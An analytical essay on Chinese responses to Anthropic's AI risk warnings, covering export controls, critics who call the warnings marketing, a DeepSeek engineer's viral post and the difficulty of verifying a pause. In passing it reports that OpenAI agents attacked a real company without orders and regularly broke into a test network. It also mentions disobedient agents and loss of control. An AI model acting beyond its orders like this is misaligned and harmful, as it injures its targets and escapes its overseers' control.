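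However, Anthropic's stance has also cost it business. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted the company to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic estimated the likely loss at billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

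Anthropic suffered a second setback on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models from all customers and did not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Critics accused Anthropic of helping to provoke the ban with its own warnings. If they are right and the warnings were advertising, the advertising backfired, because it helped to keep both models off the market for almost three weeks.

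OpenAI also has little to gain from being known for the Hugging Face break-in, which led to a lawsuit by the state of California. Some of the gloomiest warnings come from people who have left AI companies. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives tone down their fears in public. Former employees may still own shares, but accusing their old company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the share price.

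The Fudan scholars also interpret the Pentagon dispute as part of Anthropic's branding. Their theory is very hard to disprove, because it counts both winning investors and losing billions in revenue as marketing. A more modest claim is still plausible, that warnings help Anthropic's reputation with some customers and investors and that the company knows it. But a company can profit from warnings that are true, as sunscreen makers do from warnings about sunburn.

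### Do they serve to hold China back?

On this point, the critics can quote Amodei himself, who openly wants a larger American lead. Anthropic's May paper had asked for much the same measures. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, called it absurd that American executives seemed to fear China's rise more than the possible destruction of humanity. Drawing on a Guardian article, it reported that Anthropic had spent millions of dollars lobbying for safety rules while promising to oppose any policy that would help China catch up.

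The motive is therefore not hidden, as the Global Times suggests, but the warnings could still be sincere. According to a Brookings Institution researcher cited by Guancha, Amodei presents powerful AI in Chinese hands as one of the technology's gravest threats. He would then be asking for export controls out of real fear, though the controls would hurt Chinese chip buyers just as much whatever his reasons.

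In the May paper, Anthropic argued that an American lead would also offer the best chance of working with China on safety. Chinese officials have reason to doubt this, because a country two years behind has less to bargain with and may suspect that the stronger side will keep changing the terms.

Trump's reaction also complicates the charge. He dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He focused on the part of Amodei's plan that would slow American laboratories, while the Global Times focused on the part that would slow Chinese ones. Which effect would be larger depends on how well the export controls work, and neither side estimated that.

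Some of the commercial harm would also fall on Americans. A researcher at Fudan's China Institute told the Global Times that compulsory tests and audits would slow later entrants more than the leaders. A 10 million dollar audit is trivial for a company that hopes to raise 100 billion, but it could ruin a Chinese or American start-up. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made the same objection to the September proposal and called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves. The rules might therefore serve Anthropic's interests even if it had no Chinese competitors.

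### Is the danger overstated?

Chinese commentators take much of their evidence for this claim from Western sceptics. The Fudan scholars cite Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher, who called the June report a "bait and switch". Marcus argued that Anthropic had shown programming tools working faster under human supervision, which is very different from AI improving itself without people. They also cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence would require. The scholars found no public evidence for an Anthropic co-founder's estimate of a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

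Marcus is right that the share of code a model writes doesn't measure how independently it does research. An engineer may still choose every problem and reject most of the solutions. But Anthropic also cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours a little over two years later, doubling in less than four months on average. The increase is more than clever advertising, though it doesn't refute LeCun, since models that handle only programming tasks could achieve it.

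Events after June also weakened the claim. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without orders, and by December OpenAI's models were regularly breaking into the British institute's hardest test network. These events show that parts of the warnings, such as those about hacking and disobedient agents, were well founded, though they don't make human extinction likely within a decade.

Chinese officials can hardly make this third claim. On the day Guo answered the question about Amodei, TC260 released a framework that treats recursive self-improvement as a trend already under way and names human survival among the interests at stake. Liza Lin (2026) reported in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that people in China regard the fear of losing control as an American problem, and that Chinese developers dismiss the American panic as hypocrisy. But guidance from the developers' own regulator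 lists loss of control as a risk for them to manage.

People who play down the danger of AI also have interests at stake. *U.S. "AI Doomsday* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary from October, describes the American debate as a struggle over who may define "safety", and includes hardware companies that publicly reject the warnings among the participants. Chipmakers sell more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, so if commercial interest is a reason to suspect Anthropic's warnings, it is equally a reason to suspect chipmakers' reassurances.

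### The engineers' objection

The best-known attack from a Chinese engineer is a personal blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on 13 September. The post, which soon went viral, assumes that AI will become extremely powerful. Irene Zhang (2026) translates long passages from it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on a chip. He expects AI to equal or surpass him at this within six months to a year. He says he keeps helping to build AI models because other companies would build them without him and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His reasoning closely resembles Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone.

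Liu fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak systems. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share theirs. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu's remedy is cheap, open AI for everyone, which is why he works at DeepSeek.

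Liu's argument is a serious reply to Amodei, since a single company with a decisive lead would be dangerous even if its model obeyed every command. But open release solves only that problem, because it also gives attackers the best AI.

Most online comments on the post supported Liu. Some called Amodei's warnings worn-out alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Media outlets including state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Supportive comments on a viral post don't reliably show what Chinese engineers think, but Zhang thinks the anger is significant because these engineers know the American AI community best. Many had believed they shared its ideals and are now concluding that its only motive is hostility to China.

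Zhang thinks Chinese political analysts make a different mistake. They study American companies' balance sheets and opinion polls, and look for a coordinated plot against China. These are reasonable things to study, but the analysts overlook sincere belief. When Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance in the AI field that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he believes in democracy, the acquaintance found the explanation almost too simple to be true. If Zhang is right, analysts dismiss the warnings as marketing partly because they don't consider that a chief executive might mean what he says.

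### A pause on whose terms

Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that "there is more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The News International's summary of the interview places Wagner at Concordia University, apparently a mistake for Concordia AI. His assessment fits the texts well on the dangers, since both Amodei and TC260 worry about agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

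TC260 and Amodei agree much less about the remedy than about the risks. TC260 wants to manage them while development continues, whereas Amodei wants the leading laboratories to slow down. Officials in Beijing could agree that every risk he lists is real and still reject his plan.

Lian Jye Su of Omdia told The Guardian that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not endanger after spending years narrowing the gap. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as pacing that the United States imposes on China alone. Su's judgement doesn't rule out a pause that the two governments negotiate as equals. Anthropic said in its June report that laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, a more promising offer than the one in Amodei's essay.

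Even an agreement on equal terms would be hard to verify. The Fudan scholars say that inspectors can look for missile silos, while a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre. Anthropic also concedes that verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control. The scholars add that models change within weeks or months, so a treaty that took two years to negotiate might cover systems no longer in use. Smaller laboratories and open-source developers could continue to work outside it. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said that the race between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". But even if the two countries trusted each other more, each would still need a way to check what was running in the other's data centres.
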